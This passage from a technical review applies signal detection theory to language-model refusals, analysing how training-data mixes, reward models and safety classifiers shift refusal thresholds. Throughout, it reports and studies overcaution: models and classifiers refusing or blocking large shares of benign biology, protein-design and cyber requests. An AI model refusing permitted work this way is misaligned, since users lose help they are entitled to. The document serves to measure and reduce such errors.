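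Developers' own figures for F are often far lower than outsiders'. According to a LessWrong post, *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, Anthropic measured refusal rates on benign requests of 0.23% for Opus 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Outside testers, cited below, found that Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of benign biology prompts. Both figures can be right because they describe different sets of requests. Anthropic also reported very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), however, the model refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of items on five of eight biomedical benchmarks. On two of these, the refusals were concentrated in basic science, such as anatomy and receptor pharmacology.

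An Anthropic system card reports that, in tests of cyber-related coding requests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also wrongly refused more benign ones. A lower refusal threshold would produce this pattern, but without the refusal rates, readers can't tell whether the model's ability to distinguish malicious from benign requests also changed.

### Classifiers, written refusals and filters

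Jordan used status codes from the companies' servers to distinguish classifier blocks, the model's own refusals and filtered replies. Of all 7,664 prompts, the classifier blocked 794 for Opus 5, 517 of them benign, and the model itself refused 790. GPT-5.6 sol had 146 blocks, and the two Gemini models had 38 and 19. Output filters removed only three replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro and one from Haiku 4.5.

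Leaving out the blocks would distort both error rates. Counting only written refusals, Opus 5 has the lowest hit rate on HarmBench, at 59.7%, but counting blocks as well raises it to 94.3%. Opus 5 also has the lowest written refusal rate of the six models on OR-Bench-Hard, at 6.2%, which fits Anthropic's statement that its over-refusal rate is among the lowest of the company's recent models. With blocks included, that rate is 23.6%, higher than for three of the other five models. GPT-5.6 sol's hit rates would also rise if most of its 146 blocks fell on harmful prompts.

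The classifier in front of Opus 5 blocked 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard, which is benign, and 16.3% of StrongREJECT, which is harmful. The model's written refusals separate harmful from benign prompts very well on these two sets, but the classifier doesn't, probably because such classifiers look for particular subjects. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that those on Claude Fable 5 flag cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation (training another model on its outputs) and the building of advanced AI. Developers can have Fable 5 pass a flagged prompt to the less capable Opus 4.8 instead of refusing it. In that setting, an evaluator who counts every flag as a refusal will overstate F, and one who counts only refusals will miss that a different model gave the answer.

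Classifiers can largely determine benchmark results when the work touches a restricted subject. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate text-based environments, Claude Opus 5 refused 64.0% of the items and Fable 5 80.2%, while the newer Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each refused about 41%. Of all 3,696 refusals, 99.4% came with a notice about restricted cyber content. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 scored almost the same on the items they answered (44.2% and 44.9%), so most of the difference in their overall results comes from refusals.

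Anthropic says it chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's cyber abilities, and accepts that the model's classifiers will block some benign uses. It expected these classifiers to trigger less often than Fable 5's did at launch but more often than Opus 5's. On GlobeBench, they did trigger less often than Fable 5's, but not more often than Opus 5's. A model that refuses more on average across one set of requests may not refuse more on a different set.

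The language model's training mix doesn't affect what the surrounding classifiers block, so a study of the mix should either run the model without those classifiers or record their blocks separately.

### Why the refusal rate misranks models

A model's overall refusal rate adds correct and false refusals together. In *BioFirewall* (2026), asked to screen 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 47.0% and Opus 4.8 refused 44.5%. Sonnet 5 refused 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the benign sequences, while Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18. If refusing a toxin stand-in counts as a hit, d' is 0.51 for Sonnet 5 and 1.47 for Opus 4.8. It arguably shouldn't count as one, because the task was to examine suspicious sequences, and a request about something dangerous can still be benign.

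For RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 protein-design prompts in 47 sets of three, trying to vary only how dangerous the request is within each set. In one set, every prompt asks for a protein that binds tightly to a target and for a plan to design it. The target is a human receptor in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a *Staphylococcus* toxin in the dual-use version. Nineteen models responded to each prompt five times in May 2026. Selected results are below, with d' and c computed from the rates.

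| Model | Refused, benign | Refused, dual-use | Overall refusal rate | J | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 | 0.30 | −1.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 | 2.13* | −1.79* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 | 3.30* | −1.21* |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 | 2.79 | +0.49 |

*With the log-linear correction for a hit rate of 100% in 235 trials.

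Kimi K2.6 refuses the most but is the worst at telling harmful requests from benign ones, so the refusal rate misranks models. Measures of discrimination also disagree about which model is best. J, which Weidener and colleagues prefer, ranks Grok 4.20 first, whereas d' ranks Opus 4.5 first. Neither ranking is secure, because the d' for Opus 4.5 depends on an estimate of how far above 99% its hit rate lies.

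The same problem affects what Weidener and colleagues conclude about successive versions of Opus. Between Opus 4.5 and 4.7, refusals of benign prompts rose from 32.9% to 76.6% while refusals of dual-use prompts stayed at 100%, and J fell by 65%. They describe this as a loss of discrimination, but a lower refusal threshold explains it equally well. The rise in F corresponds to a shift of 1.17 standard deviations. If the true hit rate had started at 99.8%, the same shift would have raised it to 99.997%, and 235 trials are too few to distinguish those rates. The results for individual prompts are also consistent with a lower threshold. Between Opus 4.6, which behaved almost identically to 4.5, and Opus 4.7, refusals became the majority reply on 23 more prompts and stopped being the majority on none. Lowering the threshold without reordering the prompts would produce this pattern. Users who design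 human proteins are no better off under this explanation, but the remedy would be different.

It is unclear how much of this reflects the models' training. Nearly all of the Anthropic models' refusals (99.8%) carried the same "safety policy" reason, and Weidener and colleagues attribute the pattern to the whole route through Anthropic's servers rather than to the model's weights.

The score also depends on which prompts count as harmful. RefusalBench has a separate set of 15 prompts that ask for harmful properties outright, with no research purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96.0% of these but only 17.0% of the dual-use prompts, so its J is 0.92 when the outright requests count as harmful and 0.13 when the dual-use prompts do. GPT-5.4 Mini refused only 10.7% of the outright requests but 42.1% of the dual-use ones. Because the dual-use prompts include legitimate research, a low refusal rate on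 them could just as easily reflect a sensible policy as a failure to detect danger.

### Points, curves and implied curves

On a graph with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis, a finished model is usually a single point. If one model's point is higher and further left than another's, that model makes fewer errors of both kinds on those prompts, whatever the distribution of the underlying scores. If its point is higher but further right, the two points alone aren't enough to determine whether the models differ in discriminability.

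The best way to settle that is to move the threshold and measure the result. This requires a graded score, such as the probability that the reply begins with a refusal. The evaluator counts as refusals all prompts above a cut-off, computes H and F, and repeats this for many cut-offs. Hosted models often return only text, and sampling several replies is a poor substitute. Jordan asked each model four more times about the benign and controversial prompts it had refused. Between 2% and 15% of these, depending on the model, drew a mixture of refusals and answers. The rest nearly always got the same treatment, so repeated sampling would give few intermediate scores. (A looser way of handling disagreements between judges raises the mixed share to between 22% and 35%.)

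A third option is to draw the curve implied by d', using the ROC formula. The JailbreakBench rows give the following values.

| Model | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.959 | 0.09 | 3.08 | −0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.928 | 0.10 | 2.74 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.918 | 0.09 | 2.73 | −0.03 |
| Opus 5, blocks included | 0.897 | 0.08 | 2.67 | +0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.825 | 0.03 | 2.82 | +0.47 |
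| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.701 | 0.05 | 2.17 | +0.56 |

With about 100 prompts of each kind, the standard error of d' is between 0.2 and 0.3, so most of the differences in d' could be due to chance. The standard error of c is half as large, and its values span more than three quarters of a standard deviation. On this set, these models differ more clearly in their refusal thresholds than in how well they distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones.

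Gemini 3 Flash answers about one in six of the harmful prompts and Haiku 4.5 answers one in 25, but Haiku refuses three times as many benign ones. If Gemini 3 Flash moved along its implied curve until its F reached Haiku's 9%, its hit rate would be 93.0%, three prompts short of Haiku's. That estimate assumes equal spreads, which give the line relating z(H) to z(F) a slope of 1. If the slope were 0.6, the hit rate would be 89.6%. An implied curve is therefore reasonable for comparing nearby points, but it predicts a model's behaviour poorly far from the measured point.

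Both d' and c depend on the difficulty of the prompts as well as on the model. Haiku 4.5 refused 98.4% of HarmBench prompts. Combined with its 1.6% refusal rate on XSTest, this gives a d' of 4.29 and a c of 0, the threshold of a neutral model. Combined with its 45.2% refusal rate on FalseReject, it gives a d' of 2.27 and a c of −1.01, which would suggest a strong tendency to refuse. The model's threshold is the same in both cases, but the benign prompts in FalseReject are closer to the harmful ones, so the midpoint between the two groups, from which c is measured, is also closer to the harmful prompts. Values of c are therefore comparable only across models, or versions of one model, tested on the same prompts.

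### Metrics that depend on the test set's own mix

H is a share of the harmful prompts only and F is a share of the benign prompts only, so doubling the number of benign prompts of the same kind leaves both unchanged on average. The common classifier scores accuracy and F1 combine the two classes, so they depend on how many prompts of each the test contains.

If π is the harmful share of the test set, accuracy is πH + (1 − π)(1 − F). F1 is the harmonic mean of the hit rate and precision, where precision is the share of refusals that are correct. It works out to

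F1 = 2πH / [πH + (1 − π)F + π]

The table applies both of these to the two models from the earlier worked example, which have the same d' of 2.49. Model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and 20% of benign ones, and model B refuses 80% and 5%.

| Harmful share of the test set | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | F1, A | F1, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
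| 50% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Model B scores higher on both measures when harmful prompts are rare, and model A scores higher when they are common, although neither model changes. Published sets differ enough in their share of harmful prompts for this to matter. XSTest is 44% harmful, compared with 9% of the harmful and benign prompts in Jordan's pool. This especially affects comparisons of training mixes, because a model trained mostly on harmful requests will get its best accuracy on a test made mostly of harmful requests. If each model is tested on prompts from the same collection as its training data, every mix may appear to be the best.

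Accuracy measures what the developer wants to maximise if π matches real traffic and the two errors are equally bad.

### Is there a universal trade-off?

Adjusting a single model's threshold so that it refuses more harmful requests also makes it refuse more benign ones, since H and F rise together along its curve. Across different models, whether the safer ones refuse more benign requests depends on how the models differ.

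Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested 72 models as the controller of a simulated hospital robot. They used 270 harmful instructions in nine categories, such as "The emergency alarm panel is sounding. Ignore it." A model rewrote each one as a harmless instruction of similar structure and length that the same robot could carry out. The rewrites could not simply add "do not", so they still required action. On average, the models violated medical ethics in response to 54.4% of the harmful instructions, and individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. The average false refusal rate was 11.9%.

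Across all 72 models, the rank correlation between violations and false refusals was −0.10, not significantly different from zero. A universal trade-off would have made it strongly negative. In signal detection theory, if models share one d' and differ only in threshold, those with fewer violations have more false refusals. If they instead share a neutral threshold, both error rates fall as d' rises, from 31% each at a d' of 1 to 7% each at a d' of 3. Models that differ in both threshold and d' can therefore show a positive, negative or zero correlation.

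The trade-off reappeared within families, with a correlation of −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models. Versions of one family may well have similar discriminability, which would make differences in threshold easier to see. However, the evidence is thin because it covers only fourteen models, and Nakao and Takemoto looked within these two families after noticing high false refusal rates in some of their members, including 33.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 46.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

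OR-Bench, by contrast, found that safer models over-refused more, across 32 models from eight families. The two results are compatible if the models in OR-Bench differed mainly in threshold, or if its prompts, which language models wrote to resemble harmful ones, were so hard that being better at telling harmful requests from benign ones made no visible difference. In either case, a correlation across models is weak evidence of what would happen if a developer changed one model's training mix. Measuring that effect requires comparing models that differ only in the mix.

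### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Every rate above depends on how the replies are labelled. The simplest method, searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", can overcount or undercount refusals, as it did for GPT-5 mini and Opus 5 in Jordan's data. This is a particular problem in a study of training data, because replacing the example refusals in a training set may change how the model words its refusals, which would look like a change in threshold in a phrase search.

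Judge models are better but also make mistakes. One of Jordan's checks compared two judges with a human reader on 100 replies, chosen mainly from the hard cases. When the judges agreed, they matched the human 91% of the time, and seven of their eight disagreements with the human were replies that they labeled refusals and the human considered compliant. Even a small bias of this kind matters on an easy benign set. If a model truly refuses 0.5% of the prompts and a judge wrongly marks 1% of its answers as refusals, the measured F is about three times the true value.

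A faulty judge can reverse a result. In a side experiment, Weidener and colleagues gave DeepSeek R1 biology prompts with and without an instruction to refuse anything risky. One of their three judges kept marking long technical answers as "non-responsive", which counted as a refusal. Counted this way, refusals fell from 93.3% without the instruction to 77.2% with it. When they stopped counting non-responsive replies, refusals rose from 15.0% without the instruction to 31.1% with it.

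A model's hit rate also depends on how partial help is scored. On RefusalBench's dual-use prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro helped with part of the task and hedged about the rest in 64.3% of replies. Its hit rate is 17.0% if these count as answers and 81.3% if they count as refusals. Across the models, softer responses that stop short of an outright refusal were more common on benign prompts (18.0%) than on dual-use ones (13.5%). Counting them as refusals therefore raises F by more than H, so it isn't obviously the more careful choice.

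Zhang and colleagues proposed the Useful Safety Rate, which counts a safe partial reply as a success on a harmful prompt, because it withholds the dangerous part, and on a benign prompt, because it is still useful. This is a reasonable measure of what users receive, but it can't be used to calculate H and F, because the same behaviour counts as refusing in one class and as answering in the other. A model that gave every request the same cautious, partial reply would score 100% on both classes without distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones. To estimate d' and c, an evaluator has to choose one rule for partial replies and apply it to both classes.

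## Changing the mix in supervised fine-tuning

In 2023, researchers began fine-tuning copies of one model on different mixes of harmful and benign prompts. At the time, many openly available models could follow instructions but had little or no refusal training.

### Adding refusals to ordinary instructions

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. To make the safety examples, they took questions that people had written to provoke harmful replies, rewrote them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe replies, most of which were refusals. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mix.

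LLaMA 7B fine-tuned without safety examples gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples (0.5% of the data), and 500 to 1,000 examples (2.4% to 4.8%) reduced it substantially. A scoring model that rated harmfulness from 0 to 4 gave the 500-example version an average of 1.22 on malicious instructions. Scores on general tests hardly changed. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) cites this work for a rule of thumb that 5% safety data in a fine-tuning set is enough, and that larger shares can cause over-refusal.

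Adding more safety examples also made false refusals more common on 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. With 2,000 safety examples (9.1% of the data), LLaMA 7B wrongly refused more than half of these prompts. Bianchi and colleagues suspected this happened because the training data had too few examples like those in XSTest. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its next model, also found that false refusals grew with the share of safety data, but they stayed very rare on ordinary prompts.

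These results are harmfulness scores rather than refusal rates, so they can't be used to calculate H, d' or c. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, reran the recipe on four models and counted harmful replies to 518 harmful prompts.

| Safety examples added | Share of the data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
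|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 80 | 75 | 78 | 88 |
| 300 | 1.5% | 50 | 16 | 15 | 27 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 27 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 14 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

More than four fifths of the harmful replies in the top row came from one set of 178 requests for hate speech. On the other prompts, 100 examples were nearly enough.

A change in the base rate probably can't explain the whole improvement. Going from 100 to 1,000 refusals multiplies the prior odds by ten, which should lower the threshold by 2.3/d'. If every harmless reply counts as a refusal, z(H) rose by 0.9 for LLaMA 7B, as the formula predicts for a d' of 2.5. But a model with that d', trained on a mix that is 4.8% harmful, should refuse only about half of harmful requests, whereas LLaMA 7B gave harmless replies to 97%. The other three models improved by more, which makes the mismatch worse. The extra examples probably also taught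 the models to recognise more kinds of harm. This check is rough because it counts bland answers to harmful requests as refusals, which inflates H.

The threshold must still have been very low with 2,000 examples, the top of the range. If LLaMA 7B had a hit rate of at least 97% and a false refusal rate above 50% there, its c was about −1 or lower. This estimate is rough because the harmful and benign prompts come from different studies.

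### Smaller models need a larger share

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta varied the mix on a larger scale, training models on many combinations of safety and helpfulness data. It plotted each model's violation rate (the share of replies that broke Meta's safety policy) against its false refusal rate. The test sets contained more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability, including borderline ones such as how to steal the spotlight from a friend.

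The 8B model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70B model to be comparably safe. It also had a worse trade-off between answering harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. Meta attributed this to larger models being better at telling harmful prompts from borderline ones. Meta therefore used different mixes for different model sizes.

Signal detection theory predicts both results if the smaller model has a lower d'. Suppose two models must each refuse 90% of harmful requests. According to the offset formula, a model with a d' of 3 needs a mix that is 34% harmful and will refuse 4% of benign requests. A model with a d' of 2 needs a mix that is 64% harmful and will refuse 24% of benign requests. The exact shares depend on the formula's assumptions, but regardless of those assumptions, the model with the lower d' needs more refusals in its data to reach the same hit rate and will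 refuse more benign requests.

The Llama 3 experiments are good evidence that one mix won't suit every model. They are less useful for isolating the effect of the proportion of harmful prompts, because Meta also added borderline prompts with helpful replies and adjusted the ratio of borderline to harmful prompts. Meta found that the quality of the safety data mattered more than its quantity.

### Safety data that makes a model less safe

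Fine-tuning a finished chat model for a narrow task can weaken its refusals even if the task data are harmless. Adding some safety data is a common remedy. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, tested it on Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. One task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to which they added one safety example per 100 problems, or about 72 in all. The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful prompts that drew a harmful reply, averaged over three test sets.

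| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K only | 31.0% | 15.6% | 90.3% |
| GSM8K and random BeaverTails examples | 67.7% | 28.5% | 90.1% |
| GSM8K and random Aegis examples | 5.4% | 13.5% | 27.9% |

BeaverTails and Aegis are both public safety datasets. Llama 3 answered two thirds of the harmful prompts when trained with one and one in twenty when trained with the other, even though each made up the same share of the fine-tuning data.

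Zhang and colleagues then varied the share of safety data. Adding more BeaverTails examples made the models less safe. A small amount of Aegis greatly improved safety, but in some cases adding more raised the attack success rate again. They also measured over-refusal on XSTest and found that lower attack success generally came with more false refusals, as would be expected if the refusal threshold were moving.

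The BeaverTails result is less puzzling given that not every reply in a "safety" dataset is a refusal. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the supposedly safe reply starts to help. Adding such examples raises the share of harmful requests in the mix but also teaches the model to answer them. A developer who counts all safety examples as refusals will therefore overestimate the share of refusals in the mix.

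The same problem may affect Aegis. When Zhang and colleagues picked the longest Aegis replies instead of random ones, Llama 3's attack success rate after GSM8K training was 75.9%. They suggest that long replies don't necessarily carry stronger refusal signals, since models mostly settle on a refusal in the opening words. A simpler possibility is that many of the longest replies are answers rather than refusals. Where more Aegis data made safety worse, they propose that the selected examples covered too few kinds of harm and the models overfitted to them. Mislabelled replies could also make safety worse as data is added, if a model needs more data to learn which harmful requests the dataset answers. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and neither implies that adding true refusals raises the threshold.

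Two training sets with the same share of refusals can affect a model differently, even when every reply is a refusal. Zhang and colleagues took harmful prompts from Aegis and gave them all the same one-sentence refusal. Training a model on prompts it had previously answered made it safer than training it on prompts it had already refused, and this held for all three models. With cross-entropy loss, training on a refusal hardly changes a model's weights if the model already gives that refusal a probability near 1. How far the threshold moves therefore depends on the model's existing behaviour as well as on the base rate in the data.

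### Keeping the harmful examples and adding benign ones

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) held the harmful examples fixed and varied what they were mixed with. They started with two models that already had refusal training, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around such training, often through role-play or an invented scenario. For each of 5,000 harmful jailbreaks, they sampled 64 replies and had three judge models label them. They kept the prompts that drew harmful replies only some of the time, and trained the model on one of its own safe replies to each.

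In the harmful-only runs, each model trained on half of these prompts (1,194 for the 8B model and 1,244 for the 3B), either those that most often drew harmful replies ("hardest") or a random selection. The mixed runs used the same harmful examples in the same order, but alternated them with helpful replies to borderline benign requests, which looked like jailbreaks but were harmless. The table shows results on held-out prompts from the same collection, with d' and c computed from the published rates. H is the share of harmful prompts that did not draw a harmful reply.

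| Model and fine-tuning data | H | F, borderline benign | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B**, before fine-tuning | 88.5% | 22.4% | 1.96 | −0.22 |
| Harmful only, random | 96.9% | 78.6% | 1.07 | −1.33 |
| Harmful only, hardest | 97.9% | 83.8% | 1.05 | −1.51 |
| Mixed 1:1, random | 92.1% | 30.0% | 1.94 | −0.44 |
| Mixed 1:1, hardest | 94.9% | 49.0% | 1.66 | −0.81 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B**, before fine-tuning | 79.9% | 14.3% | 1.91 | +0.11 |
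| Harmful only, random | 99.1% | 91.4% | 1.00 | −1.87 |
| Harmful only, hardest | 98.9% | 90.0% | 1.01 | −1.79 |
| Mixed 1:1, random | 93.2% | 52.4% | 1.43 | −0.78 |
| Mixed 1:1, hardest | 96.6% | 66.2% | 1.41 | −1.12 |

Training on harmful prompts alone lowered c by between 1.1 and 2.0 standard deviations. False refusals of plain benign prompts rose, from 4.5% to 32.0% for the 8B model trained on the hardest prompts. Training the 8B model on the same number of ordinary benign prompts raised its false refusals of borderline requests only to 32.4%, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the larger rise after training on harmful prompts. Adding the borderline requests to the training mix moved c back towards its starting point in every run, and false refusals of plain benign prompts fell to 14.3% for the 8B model with the hardest prompts.

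The computed d' also changed, falling by about 0.9 in the harmful-only runs and partly recovering in the mixed ones. Gupta and colleagues say that mixing teaches a model to distinguish requests that look like jailbreaks from those that actually seek harm. But if the two groups of scores have unequal spreads, a change in the threshold alone can produce the same pattern.

The mixed runs provide a check on this. On a graph of z(H) against z(F), a straight line from the original model to the version trained only on the hardest harmful prompts has a slope of 0.48 for the 8B model and 0.62 for the 3B model. If the mix changes only the threshold, the mixed models should lie on these lines. At the false refusal rates of the two mixed 8B models, the line predicts harmful replies to 9.5% (random) and 6.0% (hardest) of harmful prompts, and the measured rates were 7.9% and 5.1%. For the 3B model, it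 predicts 6.2% and 4.0%, and the measured rates were 6.8% and 3.4%. One curve per model, with unequal spreads, therefore fits all the runs quite well without assuming that training on harmful prompts damaged the models' discrimination or that mixing repaired it.

Results on a different test set, WildGuardMix, were less favourable. The 8B model from the random mixed run gave harmful replies to 4.4% of the harmful prompts, up from 3.2% before any fine-tuning, and refused 39.8% of the borderline benign ones, up from 20.2%. Both rates got worse, which a shift in the threshold alone could not cause. However, Gupta and colleagues ran each condition with a single random seed, so small differences, such as the rise in harmful replies, are uncertain. They also used different rules for the two rates. A harmless partial answer to a harmful prompt counts towards H even if it isn't a refusal, so the absolute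 values of c are less reliable than the large changes between runs.

### Over-refusal without refusal examples

Lu and colleagues conclude that refusal examples in the training data are not the reason for over-refusal, which seems to contradict all of this.

Their own method uses no refusals. They trained on 20,000 Alpaca instructions with ordinary replies and up to 1,000 harmful prompts with harmful replies, which the model learned to avoid. The loss for a batch was

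L = L(ordinary replies) + λ × L(harmful replies)

where the first term is the usual cross-entropy and the second falls as the model's predicted words move further in meaning from those of the harmful reply. The weight λ sets how strongly the second term counts. They also tried a simpler penalty that just made the harmful replies less probable. For comparison they used Bianchi and colleagues' recipe, with the same prompts but with safe replies in place of the harmful ones.

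Each model's safety and its refusal rate on XSTest's 250 safe prompts were measured at several stages of training. Early on, the models were unsafe and seldom over-refused. As training made them safer, they refused more of the safe prompts, and the results for both penalties and for the refusal recipe fell along the same curve. The pattern held for all four base models.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to over-refuse without seeing a written refusal in fine-tuning. Refusal examples may still contribute when they are present, since over-refusal can have more than one cause. In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, adding safe replies to harmful prompts greatly raised false refusals, while adding the same number of ordinary examples did not. Bianchi and colleagues also saw false refusals rise as they added more safety examples.

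Training a model to imitate refusals and training it by penalising harmful answers also have much in common. Lu and colleagues removed the refusals but kept the harmful requests, in the same proportion to ordinary ones, and still taught the model to treat the two differently. Imitating a refusal raises the log-probability of refusing, and penalising a harmful answer lowers the log-probability of answering. Either change widens the refusal margin introduced earlier, and either can spread to benign requests that resemble the harmful ones. The results share one curve, as signal detection theory predicts for methods that differ in threshold but not in discriminability. The finding therefore counts against the idea that models over-refuse simply because they copy refusal phrases, but not against an effect of the training mix.

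Lu and colleagues also tried to reduce over-refusal by adding 3,335 harmless prompts built around toxic words, with helpful replies from another model. The resulting models were less safe than those trained without the additions. When the researchers raised λ to compensate, LLaMA 7B sometimes answered in languages other than English.

### Ratio, number and total

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi and colleagues added refusals to a fixed set of 20,000 benign instructions, and most experiments on supervised fine-tuning do something similar. This design changes the number of refusals, their ratio to benign examples and the total amount of data all at once. Between Bianchi and colleagues' smallest mix and their largest, the number of refusals rose twentyfold and their share of the data rose eighteenfold, from 0.5% to 9.1%. The total grew by only 9%, so it probably mattered little, but the effects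 of number and share can't be separated.

If the ratio of refusals to ordinary examples sets the threshold, a developer with 2 million ordinary examples needs 100 times as many refusals as one with 20,000 to reach the same threshold, whereas if the number of refusals sets it, the same thousand will work for both. Extra refusals may also raise d', the model's ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones, and this can't be distinguished from a lower threshold using harmfulness scores alone.

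Keeping the total number of examples fixed doesn't solve the problem. *Unforgotten Safety* did this in a related experiment, replacing a growing share of a set of mathematics problems with harmful examples. Mathematics scores fell, largely because fewer mathematics problems were left to train on. Gupta and colleagues' comparison is better in one respect, because the number of harmful examples stays the same while their share drops from 100% to 50%. But the total doubles, and the added examples are borderline benign requests, so their content could affect the result as well as their number.

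Lu and colleagues' results hint that the total weight of the harmful examples matters more than the number of distinct ones. For LLaMA 13B, they set λ to 0.70 with 1,000 harmful examples and 7.10 with 100, which kept the combined weight of those examples almost constant. Harmful replies rose only from three to six out of 518. Under the refusal recipe, which gave every example the same weight, the same cut raised them from five to 75. However, the two recipes also used different losses, which could explain some of the difference. Weights lost their influence in Byrd and Lipton's long runs, but the training here lasted only three or four epochs, which may have been too short for that to happen.

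*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) separates the effect of the harmful share from that of the number of harmful examples, though its harmful examples teach a model to comply rather than refuse. One set of runs increased the dataset fourfold at a fixed harmful share, and another changed the share while keeping the number of harmful examples fixed. A score computed from the changes in the model's weights rose with the harmful share and ranked every pair of mixes correctly, but dataset size hardly affected it. The same design would work for refusals, with H and F as the outcomes.

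Even if the effect of the ratio were well established, it would still be unclear which benign examples to count. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) compares adding 700 borderline benign prompts with adding 700 ordinary instructions to the same training set, which keeps the share of refusals equal. It does not claim that the topic of the harmless data makes the difference. However, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found much less over-refusal with 248 benign examples matched to the harmful ones than with about 22,000 from Alpaca, although the ratio alone would predict the opposite. The reply format also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), the same number of safety examples produced far fewer false refusals when the replies gave only reasons, without a statement of refusal.

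## Changing the mix in preference data and reinforcement learning

After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train a model further on preference data. At this stage, the balance between refusing and answering also depends on the comparisons used to train the reward model, in which a refusal is sometimes the preferred reply and sometimes the rejected one, and on the share of reinforcement learning prompts that are harmful.

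### How the balance enters the reward

Suppose a reward model noticed only whether a reply was a refusal and ignored the request. If refusals win n₁ comparisons against answers and lose n₂, the model's loss is smallest when it scores a refusal above an answer by

ln(n₁ / n₂)

This is the same kind of offset as the log prior odds in a classifier. A real reward model also takes the request as input, so it can learn to score refusals highly on harmful requests and poorly on benign ones. To learn to score them poorly on benign requests, it needs examples of bad refusals.

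In reinforcement learning, the language model shifts towards replies with a higher expected reward. Let a be the reward it gains by refusing a harmful request instead of answering it, and b the reward it loses by refusing a benign one. These two gaps take the place of the error costs in the earlier formula for the cut-off on the likelihood ratio:

β = [P(benign) / P(harmful)] × [b / a]

The probabilities are now the proportions of harmful and benign prompts used in reinforcement learning. A smaller b lowers the threshold, as does a larger share of harmful prompts.

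### Over-cautious models in 2022

The earliest well-documented case comes from Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes early models that gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised these models for harmlessness and under-optimised them for helpfulness. To score very well on a harmful prompt, a model probably only has to recognise it and reply with something like "I can't answer that". Being helpful is harder to learn. The data collection made the problem worse, because crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and then picked the more harmful of two. These comparisons taught the reward model what to avoid, but not what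 a good reply to a harmful request looks like. Bai and colleagues wanted a model closer to a "hostage negotiator", which would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it.

They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which the formula for β implies should help. They give no refusal rates for this fix, so it is evidence for the direction of the effect but not its size.

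They also measured how the mix affects the reward model. They raised the share of harmlessness comparisons from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points and kept the total at 42,000, which separates the effect of the ratio from the effect of the total. Most supervised experiments don't separate the two. Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. Guessing would pick the preferred reply half the time, so these models had learned a preference that was systematically wrong on the other kind. A preference for refusals, for example, would be wrong on ordinary requests.

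Larger reward models were less sensitive to the mix. In a related test, Bai and colleagues multiplied the weight on the harmlessness loss by ten. Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, the pattern matches that in Meta's Llama 3 experiments.

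### Safety data scaling in Llama 2

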